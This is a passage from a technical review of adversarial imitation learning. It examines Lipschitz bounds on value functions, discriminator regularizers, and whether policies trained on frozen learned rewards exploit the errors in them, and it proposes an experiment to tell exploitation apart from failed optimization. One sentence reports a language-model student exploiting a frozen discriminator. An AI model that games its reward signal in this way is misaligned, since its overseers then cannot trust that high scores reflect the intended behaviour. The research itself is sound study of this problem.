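| 0.9 | 2.3δ | 10δ |
| 0.99 | 7.1δ | 100δ |
| 1 | 32δ | 1,000δ |
| 1.01 | 148,000δ | 2,100,000δ |

*On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) had already proved a bound of the correct form, L_r/(1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)), where L_r, L_p and L_π correspond to δ, A and B. The proof also covers random dynamics and random policies. For a policy that ignores the state, *DeepMDP* (2019) and *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) both give the reward's slope divided by 1 − γL_p, which is 100δ in the example above. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for the optimal value function.

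The correction changes the size of the bound more than its meaning. In the example, the value is 100 times the reward everywhere, so the two functions have the same shape, but the value's slope is 100 times as large. A smooth reward still produces a smooth value here, but a reward slope of 1 does not keep the value's slope in single digits.

### A second error, in the constant

The same mistake appears in the lemma that produces C. A change in the current state-action pair affects a later reward directly through the next state and indirectly through the next action. If u and v are the reward's gradients with respect to that next state and action, the combined effect has a norm of at most ‖u‖ + B‖v‖, which the dynamics then multiply by at most A. The proof again replaces the square of this sum with the sum of the squares, ‖u‖² + B²‖v‖², and obtains C = A²·max(1, B²). Keeping the cross term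 gives A²(1 + B²).

The difference can decide whether a bound exists. Suppose the next state is (s + a)/√2, the policy sets a = s, and the reward is δ(s + a)/√2. Then A and B are both 1, so the published constant is C = 1 and the stated bound for an endless episode is 7.1δ. But under this policy the state grows by a factor of √2 at every step. After ten steps the value's slope is 70δ, and it keeps growing with episode length. The safe constant is C = 2, which makes γ√C equal to 1.4 and correctly gives no bound for an endless episode.

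With both corrections, the result is

‖∇Q‖ ≤ δ/(1 − γA√(1 + B²)), provided that γA√(1 + B²) < 1.

Blondé and colleagues revised the paper in 2022 and again in 2023, and both steps remain.

### When the corrected bound applies

For γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the condition holds only if B is below 0.14. The action may then change by at most 0.14 per unit change in the state, a limit that few useful controllers meet.

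The choice of norm makes the condition even harder to meet. Blondé and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If a state with n coordinates stays the same from one step to the next, this norm is √n, which is about 3.3 for Hopper's 11 coordinates and 19 for Humanoid's 376. A simulator that advances in small time steps changes most positions only slightly, so its A would be well above 1, and no policy could satisfy the condition. Using the largest singular value instead fixes this part of the problem, because A is then 1 for an unchanging state of any size, and the proof still works.

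Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, call Rachelson and Lagoudakis' version of the condition "very demanding and often unrealistic". It holds only if the discount factor is well below 1, the policy hardly reacts to the state, or the dynamics bring different states closer together when the agent takes the same actions in them. Their example has one action, a reward equal to the state, and a state between −1 and 1 that grows by 15 percent per step until it reaches a limit. With γ = 0.75, the value function's slope at zero is 7.27, which matches the linear formula; the square-root formula would give 1.98. With γ = 0.9, the slope at zero is infinite, even though the reward and the dynamics are smooth there. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) likewise finds that the value function has no bounded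 slope in many typical domains.

The value isn't necessarily steep when the condition fails, as Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out. Suppose the next state is 1.1s + a and the policy sets a = −0.6s, so that the state halves at every step. If the reward is δs, the value's slope is only 3.7δ. Yet γA√(1 + B²) is 1.72, so the theorem gives no bound. In the formula, the policy's reaction adds to the amplification, although here it cancels the instability. Balancing robots depend on this kind of correction, so the theorem is least informative on the tasks for which Blondé and colleagues needed it.

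Maran and colleagues prove that even without the condition, the value is Hölder continuous if the reward, dynamics and policy all have bounded slopes. The values of two points at distance d then differ by at most a constant times d^α, for some α between 0 and 1. If α = 1/2, for instance, moving two points four times closer together only halves this bound. The value therefore cannot jump, but it can be infinitely steep at a point.

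Randomness can also make the value smooth, even if the reward isn't. Maran and colleagues show that averaging a bounded function over suitable noise gives a function with a bounded slope, however irregular the original is. For a function between −M and M and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the slope is at most about 0.8M/σ. A policy that randomizes its actions averages the critic's estimates in this way, but only along the action coordinates. This supports the idea that SAC's randomness makes it less vulnerable than SAM to a spiky reward, though no experiment has tested it.

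### The theorem does not show that a smooth reward is necessary

When the condition holds, a bound of this kind guarantees that a reward with a small slope produces a value with a small slope. It doesn't show what happens when the reward's slope is large. Blondé and colleagues infer that if the reward varies by at least some amount, the value must vary by even more. An upper bound cannot support that inference, and there is a simple counterexample. Suppose the state s changes sign at every step and the reward is δs. Successive rewards then partly cancel, and with γ = 0.99 the value's slope is δ/1.99, about half the reward's.

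The theorem also concerns the exact value under a fixed reward, whereas the critic is a neural network that learns an approximation while the reward keeps changing. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge the approximation gap and expect it to be wider when the critic bootstraps. The evidence that off-policy agents need smooth rewards therefore still comes from their ablations, and the theorem adds a plausible mechanism.

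### How far a slope limit reaches

A slope limit also constrains the reward away from the training data, but the constraint weakens with distance. If the logit's slope is at most L everywhere, then at distance d from a training point with logit h₀, the logit lies between h₀ − Ld and h₀ + Ld. This range can be narrow for a cart on a three-metre track, but distances are much larger for a robot with hundreds of coordinates, so the range is wider.

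Suppose the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as after normalization. The squared difference between two random points then averages 2 per coordinate, so in n dimensions the points are about √(2n) apart. The last column of the table gives the slope limit that would keep their logits within 2.2 of each other. A logit increase of 2.2 moves D from 0.5 to 0.9.

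| Task | State coordinates | Typical distance | Slope limit for a logit difference of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 17 | 5.8 | 0.38 |
| Ant | 111 | 14.9 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 27.4 | 0.08 |

On Humanoid, a discriminator with a slope limit of 1 can therefore output a logit of 0 (D = 0.5) at a training point and a logit of 27 at a typical other point. The reward −ln(1 − D) would rise from 0.69 to 27, above the usual clipping limit of 18.4.

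More training data barely shortens these distances. Under the same assumptions, going from 500 training points to three million reduces the distance to the nearest one from about 25 to about 23. Clipping the observations to between −5 and 5 doesn't help much either, since two Humanoid states can still be 194 apart.

A real robot's joints move together, and some coordinates hardly change, so the states it visits while walking lie much closer together than the independent Gaussian points in the table. These regularities hold for behaviour like that in the data, but a policy trained to maximize reward may break them, for example with an unusual combination of joint angles, and its states would then be far from every training point.

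### Local and global limits

The calculation above assumes that the slope limit holds everywhere, which only a constraint on the weights can ensure. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalization partly for this reason. The researchers argue that a penalty evaluated at sampled inputs cannot regularize the discriminator outside the regions that the real and generated data cover without some heuristic. WGAN-GP's heuristic is to sample along lines between real and generated data, so its penalty reaches only the space between the two data sets.

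Miyato and colleagues also object that WGAN-GP applies its penalty at points that shift with the generated data, and they found that a high learning rate could destabilize training. In imitation learning, a policy that suddenly changes its behaviour may likewise enter a region where the penalty has not yet smoothed the discriminator. A large replay buffer makes the sampled points shift more slowly but doesn't extend the penalty to regions that no policy has visited.

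This matters for the value theorem because its proof needs the reward's slope to be bounded at every state along the policy's future path. One steep region later in an episode is enough to make the value steep at the start. Blondé and colleagues accept that a gradient penalty is unlikely to satisfy this requirement everywhere, so their bound on the value won't hold everywhere either. They measured gentle slopes at the state-action pairs that the trained policy visited, which supports the assumption along that policy's usual path. But the critic must also estimate the value of actions the policy hasn't taken, and those actions can lead to states off that path.

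The cart example shows how much the two kinds of limit can differ. If the logit rises by 4 per metre up to the 1-metre mark, where it reaches 1, and by 40 per metre after that, it reaches 81 at the wall, 3 metres along the track. Yet a gradient penalty sampled between the policy's data and the mark is the same as for the gentle discriminator. With spectral normalization capping the slope at 1 per metre, the logit can rise by at most 2 between the mark and the wall.

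### Why neither kind of limit makes unfamiliar states unattractive

Even a global slope limit leaves the reward in unfamiliar states undetermined. Take any logit function with slope at most L, and record its values at the training points. Among all the functions with the same limit that agree at those points, one is the highest everywhere and another is the lowest:

- highest: the minimum, over all training points, of hᵢ + L·dᵢ
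- lowest: the maximum, over all training points, of hᵢ − L·dᵢ

Here hᵢ is the logit at training point i and dᵢ is the distance to that point. Both functions have the same cross-entropy loss, because they agree on all the data, and both satisfy the slope limit, so neither the loss nor the limit favours the one that gives low rewards to unfamiliar states. The function the discriminator learns lies between these extremes and depends on the network's architecture and the course of training.

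For the gentle cart discriminator, with L = 4, these formulas allow any logit from −7 to 9 at the wall, so the reward there can be anything from 0.0009 to 9.0, against 1.31 at the mark. With L = 1 and a logit of 0.25 at the mark, the reward at the wall can be anything from 0.16 to 2.35, against 0.83 at the mark. The stricter limit reduces the largest possible false reward, but it also raises the smallest possible reward at the wall, because it restricts how fast the logit can fall as well as rise.

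Making the reward low at the wall takes information that a limit on slopes alone does not provide. The discriminator could train on examples from there labeled "not expert", which happens in ordinary AIL once the policy reaches the wall. Alternatively, the designer could choose a reward that falls with distance from the demonstrations, as the noise-based method of Diwan and colleagues tries to do.

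### What generalization theory adds

Other theoretical work examines whether a policy that matches a few demonstrations also matches the expert's behaviour in general. It treats the discriminator as a reward chosen from a class of rewards. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) defines the distance between the expert and the learner as the expert's largest advantage in return under any reward in the class. If this distance is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class. The paper's training objective also subtracts a regularizer with an adjustable weight, which favours rewards with a small penalty.

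Regularization helps here by making the class smaller. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), the main term of the error bound is proportional to

B_r·√(log N / m)

where B_r is the largest reward, m is the effective number of expert samples after allowing for the dependence between successive steps, and N is the covering number. The covering number is how many reward functions one needs so that every reward in the class is close to one of them. With N held fixed, four times as many samples halve this term. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which analyses agents that also learn a model of the environment, again uses a covering number to measure the reward class.

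A slope limit alone doesn't make the covering number N small. For the class of all functions with slope at most 1 on a bounded region of n dimensions, log N grows roughly as (1/ε)ⁿ, where ε is the required closeness. With Hopper's 11 state coordinates, making ε ten times smaller multiplies log N by about 100 billion. The functions a small network can represent form a much smaller class because the network has few weights. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the bound depends on how large the weights can be. This theory therefore offers a reason, independent of the slope, to use weight decay and a small discriminator, and both did well in the sweep.

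A discriminator class can also be too small. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that limiting the weight matrices' largest singular values, or using fewer layers, reduces the error from having few samples. But its guarantee on the true return requires that some combination of discriminators can represent the true reward, and the guarantee weakens as the number of discriminators needed grows. In the extreme case, a class that contains only constant functions cannot be used to distinguish any two policies, even if their true returns are far apart. This corresponds to the ablations in which a target slope of zero flattened the discriminator too much.

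The trade-off is harder when the true reward changes sharply. If the true reward has a slope of at most R, the expert's and learner's average true rewards per step differ by at most R times the Wasserstein distance between their data. R may be moderate for a walking robot. In traffic, if the true reward drops by 1 over the 20 centimetres around a road edge, R is at least 5 per metre, and a policy that stays close to the data on average can still lose a lot of reward at the edge. This agrees with the lower off-road scores that Guo and colleagues found under every gradient penalty.

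All of these guarantees compare policies under the least favourable reward in the class, which the discriminator has to find again whenever the policy changes. If the cart drives to the wall, some reward in a rich enough class penalizes it for being there, and the distance to the expert grows. A frozen reward is one member of the class, chosen against an earlier policy, so a new policy can score well under it while the distance to the expert is large. The guarantees therefore don't apply to training on a frozen reward.

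## Tests on frozen rewards and the question of exploitation

Comparisons of discriminator regularizers almost always score a policy by its true return while the discriminator is still training alongside it. This score measures how well the whole process works, but it is a much less informative measure of the learned reward's quality, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward for a new policy, a different robot or a planner. A few research groups have frozen a learned reward and optimized against it, but they rarely varied the regularizer in those tests.

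### What true return can and cannot show

A regularizer can raise true return by letting the policy learn sooner, by preventing collapses or by making the reward more accurate, and the score doesn't separate these effects. Co-training also corrects a false reward soon after the policy finds it, so an error like the one at the cart's wall may mislead the policy only briefly. The sweep evaluated each policy ten times during training, so an error that was corrected between two evaluations could have almost no effect on the results.

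An agent whose true return ends near the expert's is not giving up the task to collect false rewards at that point. Any reward errors along its usual path were too small to lead it away permanently, or the discriminator corrected them in time. The 30-seed follow-up therefore shows that agents can avoid lasting exploitation with several regularizers, and without any on the easy tasks, while the discriminator keeps learning. It does not show what the reward looks like in states that those policies never reached.

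A low true return is harder to interpret. In the earlier cart example, suppose a new policy trains on one of the two discriminators, now frozen, and its true return counts only the time spent at the mark.

| Slope of the frozen logit | Policy's learned reward per step | Expert's learned reward per step | True return | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per metre | 9.0, at the wall | 1.31 | 0 | Exploitation |
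| 40 per metre | Below 0.0001 | 10 | 0 | Failed optimization |

The true return is zero in both cases. With the gentle slope, the policy earns far more learned reward than the expert would, while with the steep slope it never finds the learned reward that the expert's behaviour would earn. These two problems can be distinguished by comparing the policy's learned return with the expert's under the same frozen reward.

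### When a reward pays for survival

Five of the sweep's ten tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen) end early if the robot falls or drops the pen. Longer episodes usually coincide with better behaviour on these tasks, so a reward that is always positive can produce a high true return just by rewarding the agent for prolonging the episode.

The absorbing-state correction removes this shortcut by continuing the episode after a failure. Orsini and colleagues replace the final transition with one into an artificial state, which has an extra bit set to one and every other coordinate set to zero. They also add a transition from that state to itself with a zero action. The discriminator classifies these transitions like any others, so the critic learns a value for failure instead of having later rewards fixed at zero.

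For example, suppose D is 0.3 while a mediocre robot is upright and 0.05 in the absorbing state, which the expert rarely enters. The table gives the total undiscounted reward over 100 steps.

| Reward | Stays upright | Falls at once, no correction | Falls at once, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 36 | 0 | 5 |
| ln D | −120 | 0 | −300 |
| AIRL reward | −85 | 0 | −294 |

Only −ln(1 − D) makes staying upright worth more than falling without the correction, but all three rewards do once it is applied. In this example the correction mainly helps the other two formulas, because a fall no longer ends a stream of negative rewards.

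The sweep's results fit this account, since the correction removed the lead that −ln(1 − D) had on these five tasks. Orsini and colleagues take that lead as a sign that the reward's bias caused much of the learning. With the correction on, −ln(1 − D) fell behind on Humanoid and the pen, while ln D was only slightly worse than the AIRL reward on tasks with demonstrations from a trained agent.

This could also affect the ranking of the regularizers, because the main sweep included runs with and without the correction. A regularizer that keeps the logit near zero makes the reward −ln(1 − D) mostly a survival bonus, which is the suspected problem in Chirra and colleagues' games. On these five tasks, the bonus might help even if the discriminator barely distinguishes good movements from bad ones. Recomputing the ranking from only the corrected runs would show whether this matters and would require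 no new training.

A frozen reward can have the same bias. Random expert distillation fixes its reward function before the policy starts to learn. It calculates the reward from the prediction error in random network distillation, with smaller errors giving higher rewards. When Blondé and colleagues tried it, their agents learned to survive until the time limit but did not match the expert.

The usual form of this reward lies between 0 and 1, so every additional step adds to the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that copies the expert perfectly for 30 steps, at a reward of 1 per step, and then falls has a return of about 26. A robot that stands still indefinitely at a reward of 0.3 per step has a return of 30. A policy can settle on standing still because its first attempts at running end in falls, even though running well would eventually give a higher return. This would be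 an optimization failure, because the expert's return under the learned reward would still be higher than the policy's. It would be exploitation if standing still had a higher return than the expert's own behaviour, and the low true return is consistent with either explanation.

Kai Arulkumaran and Dan Ogawa Lillrank's failed off-policy runs included random expert distillation, and the learned reward rose even as the runs failed. That is closer to what exploitation looks like, though the rising reward could still have been well below the expert's. Random expert distillation has no classifier, so neither result shows what a discriminator regularizer would have changed.

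### Retraining a new policy on the final reward

Older methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations trained a policy to completion for each new version of the reward, so the final reward had already withstood full optimization. AIL takes only a small policy step between reward updates, which needs much less experience but never tests any single reward that way.

Successful imitation can make the final discriminator less useful, because a discriminator trained only on recent data stops ranking behaviours once the policy matches the expert. If it is instead trained on a replay buffer with 10 percent expert-like data and 90 percent older data from elsewhere on the track, the optimal logit is ln 10, or about 2.3, at the expert's mark and strongly negative where only the old policies went. A new policy trained from scratch needs this difference to learn which behaviour to imitate.

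*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested how well new policies learn from the final reward of a GAIL-style method. The method used 100 expert trajectories per task and a discriminator that took only states as input. The new policies did poorly even in the environment where the reward was learned. Their true return was negative in Ant, and in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid it plateaued well below the expert's.

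The implementation included a gradient penalty to stabilize the discriminator. A penalty that helps co-training therefore isn't enough to make the final reward reusable. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward would have been worse without the penalty, or better with a different one.

Sapora and colleagues then made several changes at once:

- **All past data.** The discriminator trained on trajectories from every earlier policy instead of only the latest.
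- **Ensembles.** Five discriminators each trained on data from a different policy, and the reward was their average.
- **Random resets.** The learner occasionally restarted from scratch, less often as training went on, so the discriminators kept seeing the mistakes of a beginner.

They also changed the loss and improved the discriminator's regularization. New policies trained on the resulting reward did significantly better, given enough time. The main comparison doesn't isolate the regularizer, and most of the changes widen the data rather than smooth the reward.

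Averaging the discriminators' rewards does not remove a large error in one of them. If one of five discriminators gives a reward of 9 at the cart's wall and the others give 1, the average is 2.6, still about twice the reward of 1.31 at the mark. Taking the lowest of the five would fix this case. Sapora and colleagues use the average to get useful feedback over a larger area, rather than to make the reward pessimistic.

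Another of their experiments helps distinguish exploitation from failed optimization. They added a shaping term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which rewards the agent for moving from a state s to a state s′ where a function Φ is higher. With a final correction, these shaping rewards cancel over an episode. Each policy's total learned return stays the same, so shaping can't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy easier to find. They used an evolutionary search to choose a Φ that sped up learning under the frozen reward, without access to the true reward.

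With shaping, the new policies matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Ant they scored thousands of points above the policies trained on the original method's reward. They also did markedly better than policies trained on the same reward without shaping. Since shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, much of the earlier shortfall under that reward must have come from difficulty in optimizing it. The ranking is exactly preserved only without discounting, however, and reinforcement learning algorithms normally use discounting. The Hopper and Humanoid results also show that policies trained on a frozen AIL reward can reach expert-level performance, whereas in the language-model experiment of Ye and colleagues, the student exploited a frozen discriminator.

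### Moving a learned reward to a changed environment

Transfer tests retrain a policy on a frozen reward after changing the robot or its surroundings. AIRL was designed for this use, and its discriminator splits the logit into a reward term and a shaping term so that the reward term can be reused. Orsini and colleagues found that the shaping term made little difference to how well their agents imitated, but they did not test transfer.

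In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) compared AIRL with a method that also encourages the policy to keep many future states within reach (empowerment). They learned a reward on a four-legged Ant, then disabled the Ant's two front legs and retrained a policy. In a second test, they moved the central wall of a maze so that the agent had to take the opposite route. The table gives mean true returns over five trials. Its first column shows ordinary imitation, with the reward still training.

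| Reward | Imitation, normal Ant | Frozen reward, crippled Ant | Frozen reward, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, for comparison | 935 | 433 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 646 | 46 | −19.3 |
| AIRL, states only | 271 | 176 | −8.1 |
| With empowerment | 641 | 348 | −7.0 |

AIRL with states and actions imitated the normal Ant as well as the empowerment method did, but its frozen reward performed far worse on the crippled Ant. The states-only version of AIRL was much worse at imitation but better in both transfer tests. A researcher who chose a reward by its co-trained return could easily have picked the worst one to reuse.

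Empowerment acts on the policy's updates and replaces AIRL's learned shaping term, so the improvement did not come from a discriminator regularizer. Empowerment may help by keeping the policy from settling too early into one narrow behaviour, which would give the discriminator more varied data. The crippled Ant also has to turn its body before it can move forward, so even an accurate reward for the normal gait might not suit it. Low scores in the transfer tests therefore don't prove exploitation.

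*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) comes closer to the question because it tests how constraining the discriminator affects a transferred reward. The bottleneck passes each input through a noisy code and penalizes the code for carrying too much information about the input. The reward that AIRL learned in one maze overfitted and did not transfer to the maze's mirror image. With the bottleneck, AIRL learned a smoother reward that transferred more reliably.

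Suppose the bottleneck's code is a single number with added noise of standard deviation 1. The information penalty compares the code's distribution with a standard Gaussian, and equals m²/2 for a code centred at m. If the limit is 0.5, the expert's codes can centre on +1 and the policy's on −1. The best logit for a code z is then 2z, which gives D = 0.88 at the expert's average code. The noise makes the two groups overlap, so the discriminator misclassifies 16 percent of the examples, however easy the original inputs are to tell apart.

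This is the best evidence so far that constraining a discriminator can improve a frozen reward, but it is narrow. The mazes are simple, and the information limit applies only to training data, so an input far from the data could receive a code of 10 and a logit of 20. The smoother reward worked in the mirrored maze, but the method does not guarantee that it would work on a robot with hundreds of coordinates and a longer search for errors in the reward.

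The strength of the regularization also mattered. In an imitation experiment with video demonstrations, a heavy information penalty smoothed the discriminator and sped up early learning but led to worse final performance. Adjusting the penalty during training worked best. These results support the suggestion from the traffic experiments that strong regularization may help while the policy is poor but hold it back once it improves.

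A learned reward can also guide a planner instead of training a policy. Han and colleagues trained a simulated car from four demonstrations, each of which started within about a metre of the origin and ended at a goal 10 metres away along each axis. They then tested the car from starting positions anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square. Their planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, but it reached the goal from far more of these positions than a policy trained by GAIL.

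The square extends well past the goal, so the test includes the kind of region where the cart's reward went wrong. The learned reward and value function must have guided the planner usefully over much of the square. However, the planner's discriminator was trained differently from GAIL's, so this result doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of reward quality.

A test on a small real car separates them better. Han and colleagues took the reward and value function learned by GAIL and used them in a planner that they tuned by hand.

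| Agent | Mean distance from the track | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| Planner with GAIL's reward | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| Planner trained with its own reward | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

A planner using GAIL's reward stayed closer to the track than GAIL's own policy did, so the reward was better than the policy suggested. Co-trained return can therefore understate a reward's quality as well as overstate it. The planner is also less likely to find a remote error in the reward than a policy trained for millions of steps, because it considers a limited number of short plans. Han and colleagues give only their impression of how spectral normalization affected their method, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

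### Discriminators trained once on stored data

Offline imitation learns from recordings without trying out new actions, so the discriminator can train once on a fixed data set. In the recent studies that regularize such a discriminator, its output determines how strongly the policy copies each recorded action, a form of weighted behavioural cloning. These studies therefore don't directly test a frozen reward, although the setup resembles such a test.

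In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) train a discriminator to find useful segments in a large, mixed collection of recordings. They start from a few expert states and use a positive-unlabeled loss, because the collection may contain unlabelled expert behaviour. A first discriminator picks out the recordings least like the expert's. A second then trains on the expert's states against those safer negative examples. A regularizer pushes both discriminators toward a Lipschitz constant of 1.

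The weight on a recorded action is a discounted sum of e^(1.25h) over the states that follow it, where h is the logit. A state with a logit of 0 contributes 1 to the sum, while one with a logit of 10 contributes about 268,000. With the discount factor of 0.998, an action taken 500 steps earlier still receives 37 percent of that amount. One overconfident output can therefore make the policy copy hundreds of unhelpful actions, much as a spike in a reward spreads through a critic.

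A slope limit may be valuable for that reason. But the published sensitivity tests vary other settings, such as the discount and the assumed share of expert data, and keep the Lipschitz regularizer fixed. Yan and colleagues found their method more stable than its competitors when steps were missing from the recordings, but the experiments don't show how much of this stability came from the regularizer.

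The discriminator is also harder to exploit when its output weights recorded actions than when it serves as a reward. If the discriminator gives a huge logit to a state at the wall that no recording reaches, cloning has no action from that state to copy, whereas a reinforcement learning policy could find the wall and learn to drive to it. SMODICE, an earlier offline method that Yan and colleagues describe, falls between these two approaches. It treats the discriminator's logit as a reward and learns a value function from stored data, but then uses that value function to weight recorded actions.

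Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, did vary the regularizer. They added a term that pulls D towards a separate estimate of the expert's share of the data at each state-action pair. They made this estimate by fitting Gaussian clusters to the states and cloning a policy from each data set. The term has a weight of 1 for the first 10,000 training steps and then fades. The table gives policy scores with and without the term, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

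| Task | Without the term | With the term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.45 | 88.03 | 5.58 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.76 | 84.92 | 3.16 |
| Walker2d | 73.93 | 78.36 | 4.43 |
| Ant | 66.76 | 71.37 | 4.61 |

The gains appear on all four tasks and are several times the reported uncertainty of about 1 point. They show that better estimates on recorded data improve the cloning weights. The result provides little evidence about reward exploitation, because the term doesn't limit the discriminator's slope and the policy never searches for inputs that give high discriminator output.

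Xu and Denil developed their positive-unlabeled loss to learn rewards for reinforcement learning, while Yan and colleagues use a version of it to produce weights. In both cases, the loss changes how strongly the available data count as negative examples. It adds no information about regions without data, so a policy that optimizes a frozen output could still exploit errors there.

| Study | What the output does after training | Discriminator regularizer tested |
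|---|---|---|
| Sapora and colleagues | Reward for new policies | Changed together with the data, loss and ensemble |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Reward in changed environments | None |
| *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* | Reward in mirrored mazes | Information bottleneck |
| Han and colleagues | Reward for a planner | Spectral normalization, impression only |
| Yan and colleagues | Weight on recorded actions | None |
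| Yoon and Seo | Weight on recorded actions | Pull towards an estimated data share |

None of these studies puts the sweep's seven regularizers through the same frozen-reward test.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test of exploitation would train discriminators under each regularizer, freeze them, and then train new policies on their rewards for a long time. The test would need to control for data and reward scale, because differences in either could easily be mistaken for effects of the regularizer.

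The discriminators, one per regularizer, should first train on the same demonstrations and full replay buffer, taken from a reference AIL run. In ordinary co-training, each regularizer leads the policy to different states, which changes the data its discriminator trains on. Sharing the data removes that difference. A second round could use discriminators from ordinary co-training to test whether the results still hold.

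HalfCheetah and the door and hammer tasks with agent-made demonstrations are good candidates for these tests because their episodes have a fixed length. Adding a constant to the reward gives every policy the same bonus, so it can't encourage survival. Humanoid with the absorbing-state correction would be a useful addition because its many coordinates leave more room for errors.

New policies would start from random weights and train for up to 10 million steps, with evaluations at 100,000, 300,000, 1 million, 3 million and 10 million. A control policy trained on the true reward would show whether the learning algorithm can solve the task within 10 million steps.

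Each evaluation would record the learned return, the true return and the distance from the policy's state-action pairs to the nearest training data. Raw learned returns are not comparable between discriminators. In Han and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the costs given to the planner ranged only from −0.022 to −0.018 on the real car, against −3 to 3 in simulation. Rescaling each frozen reward so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1 would make the returns comparable, and a reward that doesn't rank the expert above a random policy would already count as a failure.

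Exploitation would then appear as a learned score that rises above 1 while the true return falls. If the learned score stays below 1 and the true return is low, the policy has failed to optimize the reward. This second pattern could make an unregularized discriminator look safe, because a policy that receives no useful signal also never finds the false rewards. The distance measure would show where the errors lie. A limit on the slope allows larger errors farther from the data, so an average over all visited states could hide the important errors.

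The experiment needs 360 policy runs, covering three tasks, eight options (the sweep's seven regularizers plus no regularizer), five discriminators per option on each task, and three policies per discriminator. Testing a weaker and a stronger setting of each regularizer would at most triple that to 1,080, about 0.2 percent of the number of agents in the original study. Only the discriminators count as independent samples, because three policies trained on the same frozen reward can all exploit the same error in it.

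| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Regularizers differ in co-training, but their frozen rewards fail at about the same point | They mainly stabilize training |
| With the same data, a tighter slope limit keeps true return high for longer | Smoothness reduces exploitation |
| Spectral normalization beats the gradient penalty only far from the data | A limit that applies everywhere has a separate benefit |
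| Smoother rewards lead policies to false rewards sooner | Smoothness makes the errors easier to find as well |

The outcome in the last row is plausible because the cart's gentle discriminator leads a policy to the wall as steadily as to the mark.

Each discriminator should also train on a smaller data set that excludes the early policies' experience. If restoring that experience helps every regularizer more than switching regularizers does, the range of the data influences exploitation more than the choice of regularizer. The results of Sapora and colleagues point in that direction, but their main comparison changed the data and the regularizer together. If removing the early data hurts the smoother discriminators much less than the others, regularization can partly make up for experience the discriminator never had.
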